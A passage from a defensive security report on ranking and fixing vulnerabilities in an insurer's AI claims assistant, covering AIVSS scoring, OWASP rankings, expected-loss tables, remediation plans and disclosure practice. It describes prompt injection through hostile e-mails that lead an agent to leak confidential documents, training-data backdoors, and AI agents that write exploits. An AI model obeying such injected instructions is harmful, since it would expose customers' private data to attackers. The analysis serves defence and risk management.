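| Context | Acts on broad information about its surroundings | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Varies widely, with weak safeguards | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Keeps memories between sessions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Identity | Takes on different roles as it runs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
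| Multi-agent | Works in a complex group of agents | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can change its own tools or code | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 7.5 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The score then takes two steps:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated a working attack, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP sets the first two values close together because attackers can often write an attack on an agent in plain language, and AI tools can turn a published description into a working attack. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones.

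Suppose the CVSS score is 5.3 for the e-mail injection and 7.1 for the reporting page. The insurer's testers have demonstrated both, so the multiplier is 0.97. With no mitigation, the injection's uplift is (10 − 5.3) × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.42, which raises its score to 8.7.

| Finding | CVSS | Sum of factors | Uplift | Mitigation factor | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail injection | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3.42 | 1.00 | 8.7 (High) |
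| Reporting page | 7.1 | 2.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 7.7 (High) |
| E-mail injection after the changes | 5.3 | 6.0 | 2.74 | 1.00 | 8.0 (High) |
| The same, rated as partly mitigated | 5.3 | 6.0 | 2.74 | 0.83 | 6.7 (Medium) |

AIVSS reverses the order that CVSS gave, which makes sense because a stranger can reach the assistant and the assistant can act. But OWASP advises assessors to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, and 8.7 and 7.7 are both High. Under that rule, the injection and the other flaw rank equally in AIVSS, whereas CVSS rated the injection one band lower.

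When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the underlying flaw. OWASP is also working on a version of SSVC for agents that would turn AIVSS bands into decisions.

### Problems with the formula

The last two rows of the table show how much the score depends on the assessor's labels. The approval step and the narrower tools lowered the score by about 0.7. Labeling the result "partly mitigated" lowered it by another 1.4 and moved it down a band, below the reporting page. If the assessor chose that label because of those two controls, the assessor has counted them twice, since they had already lowered the autonomy and tools factors.

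A similar problem can make scores too high, because assessors count an agent's tools twice. They are supposed to consider every system the agent can reach through its tools when they answer the CVSS questions about damage to other systems. They then score the tools again as one of the ten factors. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an agent's connection to internal development tools raises both the CVSS score and the factor sum.

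The formula also gives all ten factors equal weight. At a CVSS score of 5.3, each full point adds 0.46, so requiring human approval lowers the score as much as removing the assistant's memory. OWASP lists the factors that matter most for each type of risk. For manipulation of an agent's instructions, these are language, autonomy, non-determinism and context. If only these four counted, the injection would score 9.9 (Critical), and human approval alone would lower it to 8.7 (High). The weights can therefore determine whether a control moves a finding into a lower severity band.

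AIVSS is also poor at separating findings within a single powerful agent. If assessors use the same factor sum of 7.5 for every flaw in the claims assistant, even a flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 gets 7.3. Every flaw with a CVSS score up to 6.1 is rated High, and the rest are rated Critical. Eight of OWASP's own examples had CVSS scores between 5.8 and 9.4, spread over three severity bands, but AIVSS rated seven of them Critical.

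Strong mitigation causes the opposite distortion. A strong rating multiplies the score by 0.67, so the finding can score at most 6.7 out of 10 and can never be High. In the tool misuse example, it would reduce the score from 9.9 to 6.6, well below the original CVSS score of 9.4, although the framework describes CVSS as the baseline floor. OWASP chose 0.67 because it reasoned that no safeguard can remove all the risk from an agent, and it calls the value provisional until companies report how well their safeguards work. Assessors are supposed to use a multiplier of 1.00 unless they can show that a safeguard works under realistic conditions, and a company that follows this rule strictly will avoid the worst errors.

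The insurer can still use AIVSS to compare the assistant with its other systems, as long as it records the ten factors as well as the total. It needs another method to rank the findings within the assistant.

### Rankings that disagree

Published rankings might seem to offer a shortcut, but they put different weaknesses first:

| Source | What it ranks | Evidence | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
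| Alhajjar and colleagues | Components of generative AI systems | Analysis of how the components work | Training data |
| OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications | Types of risk | Practitioners' votes and public records | Prompt injection |
| OWASP's list in AIVSS | Risks specific to agents | Experts' ratings of severity | Tool misuse |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Problems that developers report | Posts on Hugging Face and GitHub | Software incompatibilities and unsafe file loading are among the most frequent |

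Alhajjar and colleagues put training data first because poisoned or unverified data can create lasting weaknesses that spread to every deployment of a model. This matters most to a developer whose model thousands of companies use. The insurer runs only one deployment and can't inspect most of its base model's training data. The researchers also list context windows and retrieval among the places with the most serious vulnerabilities, so they disagree with OWASP's list less than their putting training data first suggests.

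OWASP (2026) published its latest *Top 10 for LLM Applications* on 3 August. The top five risks are, in order, prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain, and data and model poisoning. Excessive agency means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, such as the assistant's over-broad database login. SC Media lists the other five, in order, as unbounded consumption (excessive use of computing resources), misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in the stored text representations used for retrieval, and improper output handling.

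Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For this edition, OWASP also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. According to ReversingLabs, a security company, automatic classifiers found that 6,639 of these had enough detail to sort. OWASP gave the practitioners' vote three quarters of the weight and the records one quarter, so that a single unusual year of data could not override the vote.

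The vote and the records differed most over prompt injection and misinformation (wrong answers that people or other software act on). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on the records alone. Misinformation came near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the records, and was seventh in the final ranking.

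Averaging ranks with these weights would probably not have kept prompt injection first. If it was eleventh in the records, its average rank would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11, or 3.5. Invicti describes sensitive information disclosure as the one entry on which votes and records fully agree. If that entry was second in both, its average would be 2.0, putting it ahead of prompt injection. OWASP presumably combined the vote totals and record counts rather than their ranks, so a large lead in the vote could make up for a low count.

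Excessive agency rose from sixth place. In an OWASP (2026) press release, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that expert judgement and the records agree most clearly on this risk. Larry Maccherone, founder of the company Lumenize, does not welcome the rise. He told ReversingLabs that restricting an AI system also limits its ability to find and repair its own security gaps. This concern has little bearing on the claims assistant, which does not repair itself.

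OWASP's list in AIVSS orders the risks quite differently. Manipulation of an agent's goals and instructions comes last of ten, although its scenarios include the attack that the insurer's testers tried, an e-mail with hidden instructions that makes an agent send out confidential information. Tool misuse comes first, but OWASP's scored example of it also begins with injected instructions. A risk's rank therefore depends partly on whether OWASP classifies an attack by how it starts or by what it does.

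Nguyen and colleagues collected about 2.2 million discussions and issues that developers had posted on Hugging Face and linked GitHub projects, and trained a classifier to find those about security. The classifier selected 312,868, or 14%, whereas only about 1% of the posts contained an obvious security keyword. They then read a sample of 753 and sorted them into 32 types of issue. Incompatible software packages and unsafe loading of model files were among the most frequent. Developers had often found no concrete solution to problems with models and data.

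This is good evidence of what occupies open-source developers, and it supports checking ordinary software early. It is weaker evidence about risk, because the study counts accidental problems as well as attacks and doesn't weigh posts by harm. When an incompatible package stops a program from running, somebody posts about it, but a bank whose private assistant leaks a customer's file has no reason to report it on GitHub. The 14% is also approximate, because the researchers tested their classifier on only 100 posts, 18 of them about security.

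### Why few incidents need not mean low risk

A public count includes only attacks that succeeded, that the victim noticed and that someone reported. Suppose attackers send 20,000 hostile e-mails to companies' assistants in a year and 3% succeed. If the victims notice one in ten of these 600 successes, and one in twenty of the attacks they notice becomes public, public databases gain three records.

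OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injections to companies' hard work to prevent them, which it says means that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). This is plausible, but the count alone cannot confirm it, because the number would also be low if attackers weren't interested. Tests are better evidence, and attackers using hidden instructions broke every model in both of the public competitions. Even if OWASP is right, other companies' defences should not reassure the insurer much, because a fine-tuned open-weight model with no filter may be far easier to attack than those companies' systems.

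How the databases collect records also affects the counts. A vulnerability database mostly records flaws that researchers have found in named products, whether or not anyone has exploited them, so weaknesses in a company's private assistant rarely appear. If an injection leads to a data leak, the record may describe only the leak. Wrong answers are more visible, particularly when they embarrass a company in court or in the press, which could partly explain why misinformation ranks high in the records.

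That high ranking still matters to the insurer because an agent's wrong answer can lead to a wrong payment. A security team that ranked only attacks would leave out refunds caused by honest brokers' footers.

### Ranking by expected loss

The insurer can compare attacks and ordinary errors by estimating what each finding will cost in a year. The 3% comes from its tests and the £72,000 from the earlier example of the thief who changed bank details. The other figures are assumptions, which the insurer would replace with its own:

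| Finding | How often | Cost each time | Expected yearly loss | Days to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker's footer | 100 wrong refunds a year | £200 | £20,000 | 15 |
| E-mail injection | 3% of 100 hostile e-mails a year | £5,000 | £15,000 | 60 |
| Database login | One theft in five years | £72,000 | £14,400 | 1 |
| Reporting page | One misuse in twenty years | £20,000 | £1,000 | 2 |

The broker's footer ranks first, although CVSS might not have rated it at all. The reporting page had the higher of the two CVSS scores the insurer assigned, but it ranks last.

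The order of the top three is not reliable. The Wilson interval around the 3% is about 1.4% to 6.4%, which puts the injection's expected loss between £7,000 and £32,000 a year. The number of hostile e-mails is even less certain, and if there were 300 a year instead of 100, the loss would triple. The insurer should therefore treat these three findings as equally serious and put the reporting page in a lower group.

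Comparing the savings per day of repair work can then show which of the three to fix first. If each repair removed the whole loss, a day's work would save £14,400 a year on the database login, about £1,300 on the footer and £250 on the injection. The injection figure is too high, because sixty days of work would reduce the weakness without removing it.

Expected loss also doesn't show how bad a single event could be. The broker's footer costs £20,000 a year in small refunds, which the insurer can absorb and notice over time. The thief who changed 40 bank details through the database login could have changed 400, and at the same average claim the loss would have been £720,000. The insurer should record a worst case beside each expected loss and rank a finding higher if the insurer could not afford its worst case even once. It should also record which findings depend on each other, as the injection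 and the database login did in that theft.

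## Turning the ranking into a security programme

The ranking puts the database login, the e-mail injection and the broker's footer in a top group, above the reporting page. The insurer still has to decide what to do about each finding, who will do it and which findings should stop a new version from reaching customers.

### Four possible outcomes

The insurer can repair a finding, contain it, accept it or withdraw the feature that makes it dangerous. The database login is clearly worth repairing, because one day's work removes £14,400 of expected yearly loss. The e-mail injection has no complete repair, so the insurer has to contain it with compensating controls.

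Those controls take several weeks to build. In the meantime, the insurer can stop the system from sending documents to addresses that appear only in an e-mail. If customers make 40 such requests a day and staff spend five minutes on each, this restriction adds more than three hours of work a day, so it needs an end date.

Acceptance is the easiest outcome to misuse because it requires no immediate work. An accepted finding should have a review date and an owner with the authority to pay for the loss. The base model's undocumented training data is a reasonable candidate for acceptance because nobody at the insurer can repair it, and ordinary code checks refunds and addresses, which limits the harm the data could do. The head of claims could accept the remaining risk for 90 days and reopen the decision early if anyone wanted to raise the £500 refund limit or add a tool.

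The other outcomes need named owners too. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cite research in which staff assumed that security was another team's responsibility. They expect AI to make this worse, because companies have rarely settled when the AI team should act and when the security team should. In the case of the broker's footer, for example, claims handlers wrote the replies, data engineers trained the model on them and testers found the result, so each group could reasonably wait for the others.

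### A 90-day plan

One engineer has about 60 working days in 90 days. Suppose that it takes 15 of them to write code that sends e-mail only to recipients on the claim record, and 20 to record where each fine-tuning e-mail came from. With the earlier repair estimates, the plan could look like this:

| Finding | Outcome | Deadline | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database login can edit every claim | Repair | Day 1 | Try to edit an invented claim with the assistant's own login |
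| Assistant sends documents to any address | Withdraw | Day 1 | Send 50 realistic requests and check the captured mail |
| Reporting page | Repair | Day 5 | Repeat the original attack and variations on it |
| E-mail injection | Contain, using recipients on the claim record | Day 30 | Send 300 new hostile e-mails |
| Broker's footer | Contain from day 2 by sending these claims to staff, then repair by retraining | Day 75 | Add or remove the footer in 400 old e-mails |
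| Base model's unknown training data | Accept, with the head of claims as owner | Review on day 90 | Repeat the backdoor scan after retraining |

Someone other than the engineer who made the repair should run the retest. The retest of the e-mail injection should be adaptive and include genuine e-mails as controls.

If a fix fails its retest, the temporary measure stays in place. The assistant's sending feature stays off if hostile e-mails still get through on day 30, and staff keep handling those claims if the retrained model still responds to the footer on day 75. This takes up the insurer's staff time, but nobody has to choose between missing a deadline and releasing an unsafe system.

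### Release gates and staff

A release gate is a condition that a new build must meet before customers use it. For a permission with a yes-or-no test, such as the database login, one failure should block the release. For the e-mail injection, the insurer can work backwards from the loss it is willing to bear. Suppose it expects N hostile e-mails a year, each successful one costs c, and it will tolerate a yearly loss of L. The attack success rate then has to stay below L / (N × c). Since n clean trials put the upper limit at about 3/n, the number of clean trials the build must pass is:

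n = 3 × N × c / L

If the insurer expects 100 hostile e-mails a year, each disclosure costs £5,000 and the tolerable annual loss is £5,000, the build has to resist 300 different hostile e-mails in testing. If the insurer expected 300 a year, the build would have to resist 900. The result applies only to attacks like the ones tested, so the gate needs new attacks for each major release.

Findings in the lower group should have deadlines but shouldn't block a release. Otherwise, a fault in the reporting page could delay the build that corrects the footer. Someone has to be able to grant exceptions, but it shouldn't be the manager who promised the launch.

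The plan needs 18 days of ordinary software work and 35 days of work on training data. An insurer that assigned only a security engineer would probably get stuck about a third of the way through. Claims handlers also have to correct labels and deal with the e-mails that the assistant no longer handles, so the claims department needs a share of the budget.

### Data first or permissions first

Alhajjar and colleagues recommend that organisations prioritise training data, context windows and retrieval. The insurer could follow this advice and start with provenance records and retrieval, or it could start with permissions and exposed services. The table compares the two programmes on the same 60-day budget. It assumes that the new e-mail code removes 80% of the loss from injection and that labelling every passage in the retrieval index takes 25 days.

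| Work | Days | Yearly loss removed | Data first | Permissions first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records for fine-tuning e-mails | 20 | Not estimated | Yes | Yes |
| Access labels for retrieval | 25 | Not estimated | Yes | No |
| Retraining without the footer shortcut | 15 | £20,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Read-only database login | 1 | £14,400 | No | Yes |
| Recipients taken from the claim record | 15 | £12,000 | No | Yes |
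| Reporting page | 2 | £1,000 | No | Yes |
| Total | | | 60 days, £20,000 | 53 days, £47,400 |

Starting with permissions cuts estimated losses by £27,400 more than starting with data, and leaves seven days for retests. The reverse would be better only if the retrieval labels prevented more than £27,400 of harm a year, or five to six disclosures at £5,000 each. That is unlikely while the index holds only policy documents. A hospital or law firm whose assistant searches every client's file could easily reach that figure.

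The comparison is somewhat unfair to the data-first programme, since few people who followed RAND's advice would leave a one-day repair undone. If the insurer also fixed the database login, the gap would fall to £13,000. The order still matters most for the weeks of work that remain.

For an organisation that trains models for others, RAND's order is right. Suppose 2,000 companies use a developer's model and poisoned data costs each of them £500 a year. The total is £1 million a year, and the developer can't reduce it by changing its customers' permissions. A company that rents a finished model can't inspect the training data, so it should spend first on permissions and exposed services, and deal with data through its choice of supplier and its contract. The insurer fine-tunes a model it did not train, so it should fix permissions first and its own fine-tuning data next.

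Both programmes spend money only on weaknesses that the tests found, so a list of attackers' goals can help the insurer notice what it has not tested. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 goals, 40 techniques and 112 variations. It suggests choosing the goals that threaten the business most and testing every technique under them. The insurer's six routes do not cover one of the 19 goals, which is to intercept or alter messages between an AI system and its users. The report's comparison with other frameworks deserves more caution, because Cisco sells AI security products and its framework is the only one to get full marks in all seven categories.

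### Less time to install a patch

An attacker can compare the code before and after a security patch, find the lines that changed, and use them to work out how to break into computers that still run the old version. This used to take a skilled person some time.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes attackers who have automated the work. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google's analysts found an exposed server running exploit_agent, a system that connects several AI agents to commercial and local language models. The system compares versions of popular web applications to find the flaw that a patch corrected, then writes an exploit and runs it. The server also held data stolen from victims. Six months earlier, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*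 had announced the first case of an attacker whose exploit for an unpatched flaw was, Google believed, developed with help from AI.

Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes the operation as running without a human at any stage, but the words he quotes from Google cover only the discovery and exploitation of flaws. People may still have chosen the targets or decided what to do with the stolen data, though this makes little difference to someone with an unpatched server.

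An attack on PaperCut, a program for managing printers, shows how quickly attackers can exploit flaws. OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* reports that researchers used AI to produce working exploits for two PaperCut flaws within a day. Four days later, an attacker who had probably also used AI launched exploits against hundreds of organisations. If the insurer installed patches once a month, it would have a 13% chance of installing a given patch within four days of its release. With weekly patching, the chance would be 57%.

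Faster patching does not help against zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists. Narrow permissions and closed network connections limit the damage from both zero-days and known flaws, which is another reason to start with them. Google counted 22 zero-days in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025, but one month is a small sample, and the count doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, as saying that most attackers "are still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. Google sells security services, but this claim makes the threat sound more ordinary.

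AI-written exploits often fail. After developers patched two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of non-working exploits appeared online, and security teams had to check them. With an accurate inventory, the insurer can avoid much of this effort by ignoring exploits for software it doesn't run. Google's analysts also found that the attackers' tools leave traces that make them easier to detect, but the analysts expect this to change. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects that developers will eventually use the same AI to make code harder to exploit, but that there will be a "critical window of risk" before then.

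The insurer needs a faster release procedure for urgent patches, because a two-week trial is too slow. A patch to a package or tool server that shouldn't affect the model's answers can go through the 800 fixed test cases overnight and go live the next day. If the flaw is in the software that runs the model, the insurer can restrict network access to it while testing continues. The broker's footer doesn't need the faster procedure, because no patch reveals that weakness to attackers.

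The release gate should check settings files too. Help Net Security reports that a suspected North Korean group got into companies' code repositories and changed Claude Code's settings so that starting the tool downloaded a backdoor. A gate that checked only program code would have missed the change.

### Reporting a flaw to others

Some findings affect other people. Suppose the insurer finds in testing that its open-source e-mail tool can read files outside its folder. The insurer should report the flaw privately to the project's maintainers and allow an agreed time for a fix before anyone publishes the details. The flaw can then receive a CVE number, and other users can check whether they run an affected version.

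The e-mail injection is harder to report this way. The tendency to obey instructions in a document is common to many models, so there may be no corrected version for users to install. Bieringer and colleagues argue that attempts to adapt existing reporting practices to AI security are "doomed to fail". Their case rests on several differences from ordinary software:

- Researchers can usually inspect the relevant part of a public program, but companies often keep models and data secret, which makes a reported flaw hard to verify.
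- One type of attack can work on almost any model. A record that a particular model is vulnerable therefore adds little, and a record of which attacks people are using would be more informative.
- An attacker can vary the input endlessly, so the number of incidents could overwhelm a process that needs engineers, lawyers and press officers for each one.
- Publishing after a fixed period makes sense if the developer can repair the flaw by then, which may be impossible for a learned weakness.
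- The cause could be in the data, the weights or the code, and investigators may be unable to prove which.

Bieringer and colleagues propose that companies collect harmful inputs and share them in batches they call disclosure datasets. An independent body would receive reports and keep sensitive details private. If a company could not reveal its model, it could reproduce the underlying problem on a public one. The insurer could do this fairly easily for the injection, since anyone can download the base model it uses.

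These are good reasons to change the process, but they don't show that an extended version would fail. The objection about shared weaknesses applies mainly to CVE, since CWE already has an entry for failing to neutralise text that goes into a model's prompt. EchoLeak received a CVE number even though the model's behaviour was only one part of the attack. Alhajjar and colleagues favour adding AI weaknesses to existing systems, with clear criteria for what belongs there. A sensible division would use CVE for a flawed product or configuration that someone can change, CWE for shared weaknesses, and batches of examples for attacks that keep changing.

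The insurer can also use MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of the methods that attackers use against AI systems, to label its findings with terms that other companies recognise. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects individual weaknesses and reports. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* counted only 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on AVID's public site, and considers ATLAS more suitable for daily security work. The review also says AVID does not cover deployment, although an AVID report that it reproduces has a deployment label. The insurer can publish lessons in AVID, but the database has so few entries that a model's absence from it is almost no evidence that the model is secure.

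The insurer also needs a way to receive reports. Outsiders who test the assistant without permission risk being sued or having their accounts blocked, so they might not report what they find. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or block people who test in good faith and follow published rules. The insurer's rules could allow hostile e-mails about invented claims, forbid the use of real customers' data and require testers to return any money they receive. The rules should state that prompt injection is in scope, because some vendors exclude attacks that rely on expected model behaviour. The promise binds only the insurer, so a supplier could still object to tests of its own service.

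### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure, with measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate. Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products EU safety law already covers. The listed uses include risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not claims for damaged cars or homes, so the claims assistant probably falls outside them. If the insurer later used the model to price health policies for EU customers, it would need the test records and provenance data it is collecting now.

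Bieringer and colleagues point out that the Act's rules on incident reports concern harm and impact, and do not require reports to include the security cause. A company that kept only the legally required report might therefore record that customers lost money but not how the attacker succeeded.

NIST's guidance is voluntary. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to securing AI systems, defending with AI and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST is also developing control overlays, which adapt its catalogue of security measures to particular uses of AI, including agents. The insurer could use both to check its plan for omissions.

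### Whether the programme prevents incidents

Three months without a successful injection after the repairs would be weak evidence that they had worked. The insurer had expected about three a year, so even without any repairs there would be a 48% chance of none in 90 days. A full year without one would be better evidence, because the chance of that without repairs is 5%. But if staff notice only one successful injection in ten, there is a 74% chance that they would notice none in a year, even if nothing had improved. The retests are a more useful early measure because the testers know how many attacks they sent.

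Comparing companies would be difficult too, because a company with a security programme looks harder for incidents and may record more than a company without one. A fair comparison would need the same definition of an incident, similar monitoring, and counts from before and after each programme began. Alhajjar and colleagues based their priorities on an analysis of components, which cannot show how many incidents a programme would prevent. The insurer's preference for permissions depends on its own loss estimates. After a year, it can replace those estimates with its actual numbers of hostile e-mails, wrong refunds and staff hours, and rank the findings again.
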